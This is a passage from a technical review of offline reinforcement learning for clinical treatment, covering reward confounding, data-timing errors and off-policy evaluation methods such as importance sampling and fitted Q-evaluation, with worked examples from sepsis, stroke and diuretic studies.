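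Rhee concludes that the unadjusted reward contained *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the final score reflected how ill patients were at the start, and this appeared in the evaluation as a benefit of treatment.

### What the adjustment can and cannot explain

This explanation has a mathematical problem, because a prediction based only on the patient's initial condition, like a potential-based bonus, shifts every policy's average return by the same amount. If nothing else changes, subtracting it can't alter the true difference between two policies. In the example of 200 invented patients, average survival was 48 per cent in severe cases and 91 per cent in mild ones. After subtracting these averages, treated severe patients score +2 points and untreated ones −8, so the gap is still 10 points. But if an analyst ignores severity and pools all the patients, the subtraction changes the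 gap between treated and untreated patients from −21 to +4.8 points. The adjustment then corrects for the missing severity data, although it understates the true average benefit of 7.5 points.

Rhee's evaluation included severity in the state. If the estimate changes after adjustment, the fitted Q-function may have accounted for severity imperfectly, though other explanations are possible. Imperfect accounting would support the view that the improvement was spurious, but the error would be in the estimation, not the reward.

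One possible explanation is that the learned policy changed, because training CQL with a different reward can produce different recommendations. Another is that the adjusted reward left out the penalty for death and the bonus for an excellent recovery. If a policy prevented one death per hundred patients and gave three more patients per hundred an excellent recovery (a score of 0 or 1), those two terms would add 0.006 to its value, which is as large as most of the differences in the table.

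The one-year comparison is more informative because its two final rewards differ only in the prediction that Rhee subtracted. The true improvement for any fixed policy should be the same under both, yet the estimate fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Similarly, in the three-month results that use the adjusted final score and include early deterioration, adjusting the deterioration penalty changed the estimate from −0.0065 to +0.0025 without changing the true difference for any fixed policy. Retraining or estimation error can therefore move these results by about as much as the improvement that Rhee set out to explain. Rhee attributes 218.6 per cent of the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025 to the adjustment of the final score. A share above 100 per cent is possible because the other adjustment moved the estimate back up, but it gives little reason to trust how Rhee divided the fall between the two adjustments.

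It is also unclear what information the prediction model used. Rhee describes its 743 inputs as baseline features. But according to the paper's appendix, the 421 state features came from almost the same pool, after items such as disability at discharge and length of stay were removed. The prediction model may therefore have kept those items, although in another passage a subset of the 743 inputs is described as containing no such information. If the model did keep them, the adjustment also removed some of the effect of treatment in hospital, and the amount subtracted would no longer be the same for every policy.

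A simpler analysis supports the suspicion that severity was responsible. Rhee fitted one outcome model to patients who received statins and another to those who didn't, then compared their predictions. The estimated benefit of statins fell by 75 per cent after the adjustment, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. This analysis had no policy to retrain or bonus to drop, so the fall points to an imperfect adjustment for severity, unless the prediction contained later information. About 90 per cent of patients received statins, which left few untreated patients for comparison. Among patients with a predicted chance of treatment between 10 and 90 per cent, the estimated benefit fell by 90 per cent. In a separate analysis of 32,583 patients, no treatment comparison showed a significant reduction in further strokes caused by clots.

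The study also reports an *E-value*, a common measure of how easily hidden confounding could explain a result. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both treatment and outcome to account for the whole association:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR is the observed risk ratio. If a treatment appears to double the chance of a good outcome, RR is 2 and the E-value is about 3.4. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the improvement of 0.0101 and concluded that E-values do not capture confounding that enters through the reward.

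That figure is misleadingly high because Rhee obtained a risk ratio by dividing the improvement by its standard error, which makes the result depend on how precise the estimate is. The same improvement has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302 depending on how many of the 15 evaluation runs count as independent. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and likely to overestimate. The usual conversion for a continuous outcome divides by the standard deviation between patients. If that is 1.7 points on the Rankin Scale, an improvement of 0.06 points gives an E-value of about 1.2, which means that even weak confounding could explain the result.

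The findings come from a single registry of large Korean hospitals, where most doctors already followed the guidelines, so a program had little room to improve on their decisions. The problem was also barely sequential, since 98.3 per cent of the state features hardly changed between the two decisions. Six of the seven that did change recorded the treatments. Rhee, the only author, works for JLK, a company that develops medical AI. The study gives good reason to distrust small improvements that vanish when the reward changes in ways that shouldn't matter, but weaker evidence about why they vanish.

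### When a model copies the withdrawal of treatment

Some of the sickest patients receive less treatment because doctors and families have chosen comfort care instead. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for the effects of these decisions in two sepsis models trained on MIMIC-III. They altered each patient's recorded lactate and observed how the recommended treatment changed. High lactate is a warning sign, and sepsis guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment.

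Ren and Liao tested 15 lactate levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above. MedDT, a decision transformer, reduced its vasopressor doses as lactate rose. At moderate to high levels, its treatment intensity was about 15 per cent lower than at the lowest lactate level, though it partly recovered at the highest levels. Their own model, which combines CQL with weights based on the probability of treatment, increased intensity steadily by about 10 per cent.

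Ren and Liao link MedDT's behaviour to comfort care. In the records, very high lactate often coincides with a switch to palliative treatment and lower doses, and the model appears to have learned this association as a rule. Following that rule could be fatal for a patient whom doctors were still trying to save. The explanation is plausible, but the lactate test alone can't establish it. The test changes lactate while leaving blood pressure and everything else as recorded, which can create patients unlike any in the data, and the model may respond to them erratically. Retraining MedDT without the comfort-care patients would test the explanation more directly.

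A program that learns from outcomes could make the opposite mistake. If low vasopressor doses often precede death because doctors have stopped trying to prolong life, a reward for survival makes low doses look deadly, and the program may recommend too much for other patients. Excluding patients whose doctors had stopped trying to prolong life, as the AI Clinician's designers did, prevents this only if the records identify them.

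## How can the timing of records mislead the program?

Records of comfort care mislead a program because they often omit why treatment changed. Even when the database contains everything the doctor knew, a program can go wrong if researchers lose track of the order of events, as often happens while they prepare the data.

Hospital events happen at irregular times. A monitor may record blood pressure every few minutes, laboratory results can be hours apart, and doctors change a dose whenever they think it necessary. The usual learning methods need one state and one action at each step, so researchers cut each stay into windows of equal length. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour windows, as the AI Clinician did. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement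 learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies from across medicine. Of these, 43 converted the records to regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

Within each window, researchers typically average the vital signs, add up the fluids and take the highest vasopressor dose. If a window has no new measurement, they often carry the last one forward. Each window then has one summary of the patient's condition and one treatment, and the researchers must decide which summary to pair with which treatment.

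### A drug paired with its own effect

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure falls from 75 to 55 mmHg at 9:00. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 9:30 and the pressure immediately returns to 75 (these numbers are invented). The window from 8:00 to 12:00 contains half an hour of low pressure and three and a half hours of normal pressure, so its average is 72.5. Nobody can calculate that average before noon. If researchers pair it with the dose given in the same window, the doctor appears to have given norepinephrine to a patient whose pressure was already nearly normal, when in fact the drug had raised it.

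This pairing can completely hide a drug's benefit. In another invented example, 200 patients have had low blood pressure for hours by 8:00, and a randomly chosen half receive a vasopressor immediately. The random selection rules out confounding by indication.

| Condition at noon | Patients given vasopressor | Survivors | Patients not given it | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure recovered | 80 | 72 (90%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
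| Pressure still low | 20 | 10 (50%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 66 (66%) |

The drug saves 16 more patients in every hundred by raising their blood pressure. But if the state is the patient's condition at noon, the program treats the raised pressure as part of the patient's condition before treatment. It then compares patients within each of the first two rows, where survival is the same with or without the drug, so it assigns the same Q-value to giving the drug and withholding it.

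Pairing the noon summary with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00 corrects the error. This matches how the program would be used, since at noon it would have the morning's measurements and would have to recommend a dose for the afternoon. The morning's treatment then goes with the summary completed at 8:00. All 200 patients had low pressure in that summary, so the program compares 82 per cent survival with 66 per cent.

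Shengpu Tang and colleagues studied this error in *Off by a beat* (2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80 per cent of the sepsis studies they examined, including their own earlier work. In simulations based on real clinical data, policies trained on the misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. With the correction, simulated mortality fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

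The university's announcement doesn't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. If 20 per cent of patients would otherwise die, a relative reduction would save about two patients per hundred, and a fall in percentage points would save eight to ten. Both figures depend on how accurately the simulation represents the effects of treatment, so the contrast between the two alignments is better evidence than the size of the benefit.

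### When the cause falls inside the window

The correction doesn't fix the case of the patient whose pressure fell at 9:00. It pairs the norepinephrine with the summary completed at 8:00, when the pressure was still normal. The fall appears only in the noon summary, so the doctor now seems to have given norepinephrine to a stable patient whose pressure then fell.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in 12,238 patients from MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin. They looked for high blood glucose followed by an increase in insulin, which came after a median of 14 minutes, and for low glucose followed by a reduction, which came after a median of 8 minutes. The corrected alignment, applied with windows of one to four hours, reversed the order of more than 70 per cent of these pairs because the measurement and the response fell in the same window.

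Longer windows reversed more of them. If windows start at arbitrary times, a measurement and a response 14 minutes later fall in the same one-hour window 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour window 94 per cent.

Averaging also hides dangerous measurements. Glucose readings of 3 and 9 millimoles per litre average 6, which is normal, but a reading of 3 requires prompt action. In the insulin records, averaging hid many episodes of high and low glucose, and windows often merged several dose changes into one.

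Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed that this loss of detail can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. In their simulation, treatment was more likely when recent measurements were low. They averaged the measurements over windows of different lengths but kept the exact timing of the treatments. They gave the program all the details of the simulated system except the treatment's effect. When treatment depended strongly on the measurements, the program estimated a negative effect for the two longest windows, although the true effect was positive.

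When treatment didn't depend on the measurements, every window length gave an accurate estimate. The error was therefore due to confounding, because averaging removed the values that had prompted treatment. A model that used the original measurements and their times avoided this error.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that if grouping records removes a distinction on which an evaluation depends, no amount of additional data can restore it. They illustrate this with step counts from HeartSteps, a trial of suggestions for physical activity. A later version of HeartSteps checked whether a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When Lee and colleagues grouped the minute-by-minute counts into five-minute totals, they could no longer tell whether this was true at about 7 per cent of 6,590 time points.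 With 30-minute totals, the figure was typically 49 per cent.

Adding the recorded 40-minute total back to the data resolved every case, so the most useful remedy may be to keep the specific information doctors act on. For example, a sepsis dataset could store the average blood pressure in each time window along with the lowest reading and when it occurred.

### Do shorter steps produce better policies?

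With shorter windows, more causes fall in a different window from their responses. Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the corrected alignment. They trained policies with BCQ, which needs an estimate of how often clinicians choose each treatment. One version of BCQ calculated these frequencies from similar patients before training and kept them fixed. The other trained a neural network to estimate them.

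They tested every policy on records cut at all four lengths. If the test windows were shorter than the policy's own steps, they repeated its recommendation across them. If the windows were longer, they assumed that its first recommendation applied throughout. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the estimated values are survival percentages. These are the results for the version with fixed frequencies:

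| Policy's time step | 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall and were the most stable. The evidence for this is weak, because all but one of the sixteen 95 per cent intervals include the clinicians' value of 94.1, and the remaining one begins just above it. The highest estimate, 97.6, has an effective sample size of only 26 patients.

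The ranking also changed with the neural-network version, where the eight-hour policy had the highest estimate on three of the four sets of records. Those estimates had effective sample sizes of only 2 to 19 patients. Sun and Tang kept the discount factor at 0.99 per step for every policy, so the policies with shorter steps discounted later survival more heavily. The choice of time step clearly affects the results, but this comparison can't identify the best one.

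Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. Sun and Tang's main evaluation method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles the new policy's recommendations. An 80-hour stay has 10 decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with hourly ones. If a policy had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with the clinician at each decision, independently of the others, it would agree throughout 60 per cent of stays with 10 decisions but only 1.7 per cent of stays with 80.

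Clinicians often leave a dose unchanged for hours, so real hourly decisions are less independent. Even so, the effective sample size for the policies in the table was 306 to 341 patients on eight-hour records and only 26 to 50 on hourly records.

Shorter windows also make active treatment a smaller share of the recorded decisions. If a half-hour infusion of fluid falls within one four-hour window, splitting that window into four hourly ones leaves at least two with no fluid. Methods that favour common treatments, such as BCQ and CQL, may then recommend "no fluid" more often. Learning also becomes harder, because the Bellman equation has to carry the survival reward back through more steps, each of which can add error.

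### A trial in simulated patients

Frost and colleagues tested how a policy trained on regular intervals performs when it has to make decisions at irregular ones. They used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. Of its 30 virtual patients, 18 provided the training data and six were reserved for the final test. In the regular version, a program chose an insulin dose every 10 minutes. In the irregular version, the next decision came after a random delay of 10 minutes to two hours, and the dose stayed the same until then.

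A moderately successful program generated the records by acting as the clinician in the irregular version. The researchers prepared them in three ways. The first kept the original timing. The second, *interpolation*, treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, so a dose that stayed the same for an hour became six separate choices. The third, *binning*, averaged measurements and doses over two or four hours, with the corrected alignment. The researchers then trained policies on each dataset with CQL, IQL and plain imitation.

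CQL and IQL did best with the original timing, and both clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results were worse with interpolation, worse still with two-hour binning, and worst with four-hour binning. Every policy trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, and performance was up to 60 per cent lower than with the original timing.

The pattern was similar in LavaGap, a simple game in which a program must cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the irregular version, the gap between decisions varied from one to three steps. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (preprint, 2026) reports that only policies trained on the original timing beat the program that produced the records.

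Interpolation causes harm even though it doesn't average measurements. A policy trained to make decisions every 10 minutes may choose a high insulin dose that it would lower at the next decision. If that decision comes two hours later, the patient receives too much insulin. Training on interpolated data also gave disappointing results when decisions did come every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate over the larger number of decisions until the patient reaches a condition unlike any in the records.

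The 60 per cent loss is not a reliable estimate for hospitals. Neither version of the simulator left more than two hours between decisions, so the policies trained on four-hour averages always had to make decisions more often than in training. Part of their loss may come from this mismatch rather than from averaging. The delays were also random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to unstable patients. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that the simulator may be more sensitive to lost information because it has few measurements.

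They recommend keeping the original times and using a *semi-Markov* model, in which steps can have different lengths. If the next decision comes after a time Δt, the program learns from:

r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

Here r includes all the rewards during the interval, and a longer delay discounts the next state's value more heavily. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* shows how to adapt nearly any offline method based on Q-values in this way.

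The model still needs realistic decision times. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* points out that these depend on how clinicians judge the patient's condition. If a hospital ran the policy on a fixed schedule, the timing would again differ from the training data.

### Why new test patients don't reveal the error

Researchers usually reserve some patients for testing, which shows whether a program has merely memorised its training data. This test doesn't reveal a timing error if researchers prepare both sets of records the same way. In the vasopressor example, another 200 patients would again show equal survival with and without the drug within each group, so the wrong Q-values would pass the test. They would also pass a test on records from a second hospital if researchers aligned those records the same way.

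The diabetes simulator let Frost and colleagues measure this effect by comparing each estimate with the policy's actual performance. On the binned records, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. Its estimates for the CQL and IQL policies were reasonably accurate on the records with original timing and on the interpolated records, even though interpolation had produced worse policies.

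Researchers without a simulator can still check the prepared data for information from the future. They can keep a copy of the records with the original times and replay each stay, giving the program only the results that clinicians could have seen at each decision. If its recommendations change, the prepared data probably contained later information or had lost something important. The replay can't show how patients would have responded to the new recommendations.

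## How can a policy be judged before any patient is treated by it?

Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate, from records of patients treated by clinicians, the average return a new policy would have achieved. One approach gives extra weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would recommend. Another fits a model of outcomes and uses it to predict the new policy's results. Neither approach can correct for hidden confounding or misaligned records.

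### Reweighting the recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives each patient a weight that compares two probabilities at every decision. One is the chance that the new policy, π_e, would give the treatment the patient received, and the other is the chance that clinicians, π_b, would give it:

w = [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_e(aₙ | sₙ) / π_b(aₙ | sₙ)]

estimate = (w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N) / N

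Here R is a patient's return and N is the number of patients. If clinicians gave a treatment to a quarter of patients in some state and the new policy would give it to half, each patient in that state who received it counts double at that step.

The estimate is correct on average if clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy might choose, and if the probabilities of the clinicians' choices are right. Nobody recorded those probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, calls the precision of these estimates critical. Small errors multiply across decisions, so if the true probability is 0.50 at each of 18 decisions and the estimate is 0.45, a matching patient's weight comes out almost seven times too large.

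Most learned policies always recommend the same treatment in a given state, so a single disagreement with the clinician sets a patient's weight to zero. A clinician who decides every four hours makes 18 decisions in 72 hours. If each decision independently has a one-half chance of matching the policy's, the chance that all 18 match is 1 in 262,144. A dataset of 10,000 patients would then contain about 0.04 such patients on average.

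About 96 per cent of such datasets contain no match, so the estimate is zero. If one patient matches and survives, with survival scored as 1, the estimate is 262,144 / 10,000, or a survival rate of about 2,600 per cent. These estimates average out to the right answer over many hypothetical datasets, but a hospital has only one dataset.

In their 2018 sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues split the patients at random 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and evaluated it on the remaining patients. The possible returns ran from −100 to +100, but the unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. A *per-decision* version of the estimator reduces the variation by ignoring treatments given after each reward, but this doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end.

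### Effective sample size

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

estimate = (w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates a policy's value as a weighted average of recorded returns, so the estimate can't fall outside the range of possible returns. However, the estimate is biased, and the bias disappears only as the number of informative patients grows. Komorowski and colleagues used WIS to evaluate the AI Clinician and acknowledged that its confidence interval might be biased too.

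A single patient can still dominate the average. The *effective sample size* measures how far this has happened:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal. Suppose that one of ten patients has a weight of 8, four have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 0. The effective sample size is then 12² / (64 + 4), or about 2.1. If the patient with a weight of 8 and two of the four with a weight of 1 survive, weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates survival at 83 per cent. If the patient with a weight of 8 had died, the estimate would be 17 per cent.

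The effective sample size falls quickly as a policy moves away from current practice. If clinicians give each of two treatments half the time at each of 18 decisions, data from 10,000 patients provide an effective sample size of about 4,900 for a policy that gives one of the treatments 60 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent it is about 180, and at 100 per cent there is usually no patient whose treatments all match the policy. Gottesman and colleagues therefore suggest evaluating policies that allow several treatments in each state, which would also leave the clinician a choice.

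In one study's test of its own learned policy, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, so the effective sample size was at most 25. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps.

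### Why withholding all treatment can score best

In the same study, a weighted form of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the learned policy and the clinicians. The AI Clinician's evaluation had a similarly odd result, which became the centre of a dispute. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in the original paper's figure, giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model, which they wrote "does not pass the smell test".

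The patients who go untreated throughout can be almost all mildly ill, even when the state records severity perfectly. In a hypothetical group of 20,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half severely ill, and each faces ten treatment decisions. At each decision, clinicians withhold drugs from a mild patient 90 per cent of the time and from a severe patient 30 per cent of the time. The expected number of patients who receive no drugs at any of the ten decisions is then about 3,500 for the mild group and 0.06 for the severe group.

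Suppose that, without treatment, 95 per cent of mild patients and 20 per cent of severe patients would survive. The no-treatment policy's true survival rate is 57.5 per cent, but WIS will almost always estimate it at near 95 per cent, because the records almost never contain an untreated severe patient. Such a patient would carry an enormous weight and pull the estimate down. The effective sample size is about 3,500, so it does not reveal the problem.

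Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician benefited from the same effect, because patients hardly counted in its score if it would have treated them very differently than their doctors did. If doctors treated a very sick patient well and the patient died anyway, the death lowered the score of the clinicians' policy but not the AI Clinician's.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that WIS evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, and say its value therefore can't be compared with those of the other policies. They deny that the AI Clinician had the same advantage. They argue that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have produced a policy that mostly withholds drugs, but the AI Clinician's policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI Clinician's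 is, yet has the lowest value of all.

Neither argument settles the matter. The AI Clinician learned its doses from a transition model, so those doses are little evidence of bias in the separate method that scored them. The clinicians' policy scored lowest on an evaluation that counted every patient equally, so it could not benefit from dropping difficult cases. The reply also correctly states that little can be inferred from weighted importance sampling (WIS) where the two policies differ, whichever was right. The high score is therefore weak evidence about the decisions the AI Clinician would change.

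Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, with less convincing results. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into one-hour steps. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equate with 30 per cent mortality, compared with 40 per cent mortality among the actual patients. In one patient's record, this policy recommended no treatment for hours while mean blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on a group that excluded everyone who had not received both treatments, and that a single patient proves nothing. The objection is sound for the reproduction, but it does not apply to the zero-drug result, which came from the original paper.

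### Lower mortality where doctors agreed with the program

Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Such results usually appear as a U-shaped curve of mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses. The curve is lowest where the difference is zero, which makes it look as if following the advice saved lives.

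Gottesman and colleagues drew these curves for a learned policy, a policy that picked treatments at random, and one that never treated anyone. All three policies produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

This happens partly because of confounding by indication, in which sicker patients receive higher doses, and partly because of how researchers group doses. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so when researchers divide them into quartiles, the typical dose in every group except the highest is close to zero on the graph's scale. The difference between the given and recommended dose is then roughly the given dose, whatever the policy recommends.

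In an invented example, 900 patients receive little or no vasopressor and 90 die, while 100 receive a high dose and 50 die. Any policy that recommends a low dose for everyone will show 10 per cent mortality where doctors agreed with it and 50 per cent where they didn't. Unlike importance sampling, the curve includes no adjustment for why doctors chose the dose.

### Predicting the return with fitted Q-evaluation

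Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) doesn't need whole courses of treatment to match. It holds the policy π fixed and repeatedly fits a Q-function to this target, calculated from each recorded step:

target = r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the treatments the policy might give next. Q-learning would use the highest Q-value here, whereas fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses the value of what the policy would do. When the fitted values settle, researchers average them over the patients' first states to estimate the policy's return. A patient whose doctor agreed with the policy only on the second day can still contribute information about that day.

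This efficiency depends on stronger assumptions. The state has to contain everything relevant from the patient's history, and the chosen type of function has to be able to represent the true Q-values. The records must still include enough examples of each treatment the policy would choose. In the invented example of a rare treatment given to four patients who happened to do well, FQE gives the same value of 1.00 as Q-learning did. A separate set of test patients corrects this overestimate only if enough of them received the treatment.

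Rhee called FQE the least problematic method available for the stroke registry, but stressed that it still relies on assumptions.

### Combining the two

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision:

estimate = average of [V(s) + w × (R − Q(s, a))]

V(s) is the predicted return under the new policy, and Q(s, a) is the predicted return for the treatment the patient actually received. The bracketed term on the right is the model's error for that patient.

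Suppose the policy gives everyone a treatment that half the patients received, so the correct weight is 2 for those patients and 0 for the rest. The model predicts 70 per cent survival with this treatment, but only 60 per cent of the patients who received it survived. The estimate is 0.70 + ½ × 2 × (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.60, which matches the observed survival even though the model was wrong. If the model correctly predicts 60 per cent but the weight is wrongly set to 1.5, the average error is zero and the estimate is still 0.60. The method is called "doubly robust" because it protects against either mistake. If the model predicts 70 per cent and the weight is 1.5, both are wrong and the estimate is 0.625.

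In a long illness, the doubly robust method applies a correction at every step, and each correction is multiplied by the product of all the weights so far. After 18 decisions these products are enormous again, and the estimate can fall outside the range of possible values. A weighted version (WDR) reduces this problem by dividing by the total weight at each step, but it introduces some bias.

Gottesman and colleagues found that weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimation gave their learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy, with a fairly narrow spread. The advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model. The model used in the WDR estimate was far too optimistic. It put the learned policy's value at about 70, but with their discount factor and the usual stay of 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would score about 51. To reach 70, every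 patient would have to survive and leave after about seven steps.

### When the methods disagree

A recent sepsis study shows how far apart the answers can be. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, evaluated one learned policy and the clinicians' policy on the same test patients:

| Method | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
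|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| WDR | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The learned policy scores higher than the clinicians each time. The clinicians' average return can be calculated directly from the records, because they treated these patients. If all the methods measured the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong about the clinicians' return by several points, while its estimated improvement for the learned policy is less than one point.

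Agreement among methods is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because they use the same patients, states and rewards, and WDR, like FQE, fits a Q-function. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates for each policy, from WIS, FQE, WDR and simulated patients in a learned model, because each has a different balance of bias and variance. For WIS, the study mixes its estimate of clinicians' behaviour with a 5 per cent chance of a uniformly random treatment. With 25 treatments, this would give each at least a 0.2 per cent chance, so no single step could multiply a weight by more than 500. The mixing makes extreme weights less likely but slightly distorts the estimate of clinicians' behaviour.

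*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a University of California thesis, compared plain imitation of clinicians, CQL and BCQ. The estimates varied widely under both WIS and FQE, and the confidence intervals overlapped. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The algorithms' apparent performance changed considerably with the evaluation measure and how the problem was set up, and a random policy sometimes scored higher than the learned ones.

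### Choosing one policy from many

Researchers usually train several policies, varying the number of states, the degree of caution and the random starting point, and then choose one. To guide that choice, an evaluation method only has to rank the policies correctly, so it can still work if it overrates them all by the same amount.

In 2021, Shengpu Tang and Jenna Wiens compared evaluation methods by how well they ranked policies for simulated sepsis patients. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) gave the most accurate rankings but required a lot of computation, so Tang and Wiens proposed first narrowing the list of policies with a method that needs less computation. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset and benchmark for insulin treatment in intensive care, cites their study among its reasons for using FQE.

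Choosing the policy with the highest estimate introduces another bias. If 100 equally good policies have estimates with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the one with the highest estimate will appear about 7.5 points better than it is, on average, assuming the errors are independent. Re-estimating the chosen policy on data from a fresh set of patients removes this bias, as long as researchers use those data only once, after making their choice.

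### A policy for diuretics that mostly defers to doctors

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built these precautions into a procedure called PROP-RL. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which helps patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs. The policy decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give the drug. The team developed it on 29,765 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2015 to 2018 and reserved 6,805 stays from 2019 for the final test. All the stays were by patients who needed oxygen soon after admission.

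One study divided its development data into training and validation sets in ten different ways and chose the settings, including the definition of patient states, that did well across all ten. It trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and an additional penalty for uncertain regions. Where the predicted outcome was similar under either option, the policy left the decision to the doctor. The study selected policies with weighted importance sampling (WIS) and rejected any whose effective sample size was below 10 per cent of the validation set.

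The final policy had 60 states. It deferred to doctors in 36, recommended their more common choice in 22 and departed from it in only two. In those two states it always gave the diuretic, whereas doctors gave it about a third of the time. WIS produced these estimates for the 2019 patients:

| Patients | Mortality under doctors | Mortality under the policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
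|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.22% | 5.70% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two states | 3.80% | 2.22% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) | 550 |

These effective sample sizes are far larger than in the sepsis studies, mainly because the policy departs so little from what doctors do. When the team removed the rule for deferring to doctors, no policy reached the 10 per cent minimum. The repeated data splits also mattered, because with only one split and one definition of the states, the procedure could produce a policy with an estimated mortality as high as 7.46 per cent, which is higher than the doctors' own.

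For all patients, the interval just includes zero, although the paper's one-sided test gives p = 0.03. The reduction is about 35 deaths among 6,805 stays, and about 34 of these are in the smaller group, so nearly all the benefit comes from giving more diuretics in two patient states.

Patients in these states were older than average and had mild kidney problems, which could explain the doctors' reluctance. They also varied widely. In one of the states, BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, averaged 540, with a standard deviation of 961. If doctors withheld the drug from the frailer patients within a state, those who received it would have survived more often even if it did nothing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding may remain. Three other evaluation methods showed similar improvements, but the same confounding would bias them too.

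Another difficulty is that patients join the smaller group only after reaching one of the two states, possibly several days into the stay, and earlier treatment can affect who reaches them. The policy might therefore change who is in the group as well as how they fare.

### Testing the evaluation methods on simulated patients

Researchers can check an off-policy estimate for real patients only by treating patients with the policy. In a simulator, they can run the policy, observe its true performance there and compare it with each method's estimate.

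*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) presents a simulator for testing policies before they are used on patients. It generates imaginary diseases with hidden states, symptoms that only partly reveal those states, and treatments that work in some states but not others. Treatment continues until the patient recovers or a time limit is reached. The reward depends on recovery, symptoms, the cost of treatment and harmful events.

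Hargrave and colleagues simulated a sequential randomised trial with 131,072 patients for each of eight diseases, trained policies on the results with seven methods, and tested each policy on 1,000 new simulated patients. CQL, ordinary deep Q-learning and IQL did better on average than a simulated doctor who followed general evidence but couldn't identify the hidden state. The researchers caution that this advantage doesn't seem to extend to the smaller datasets typical of medicine.

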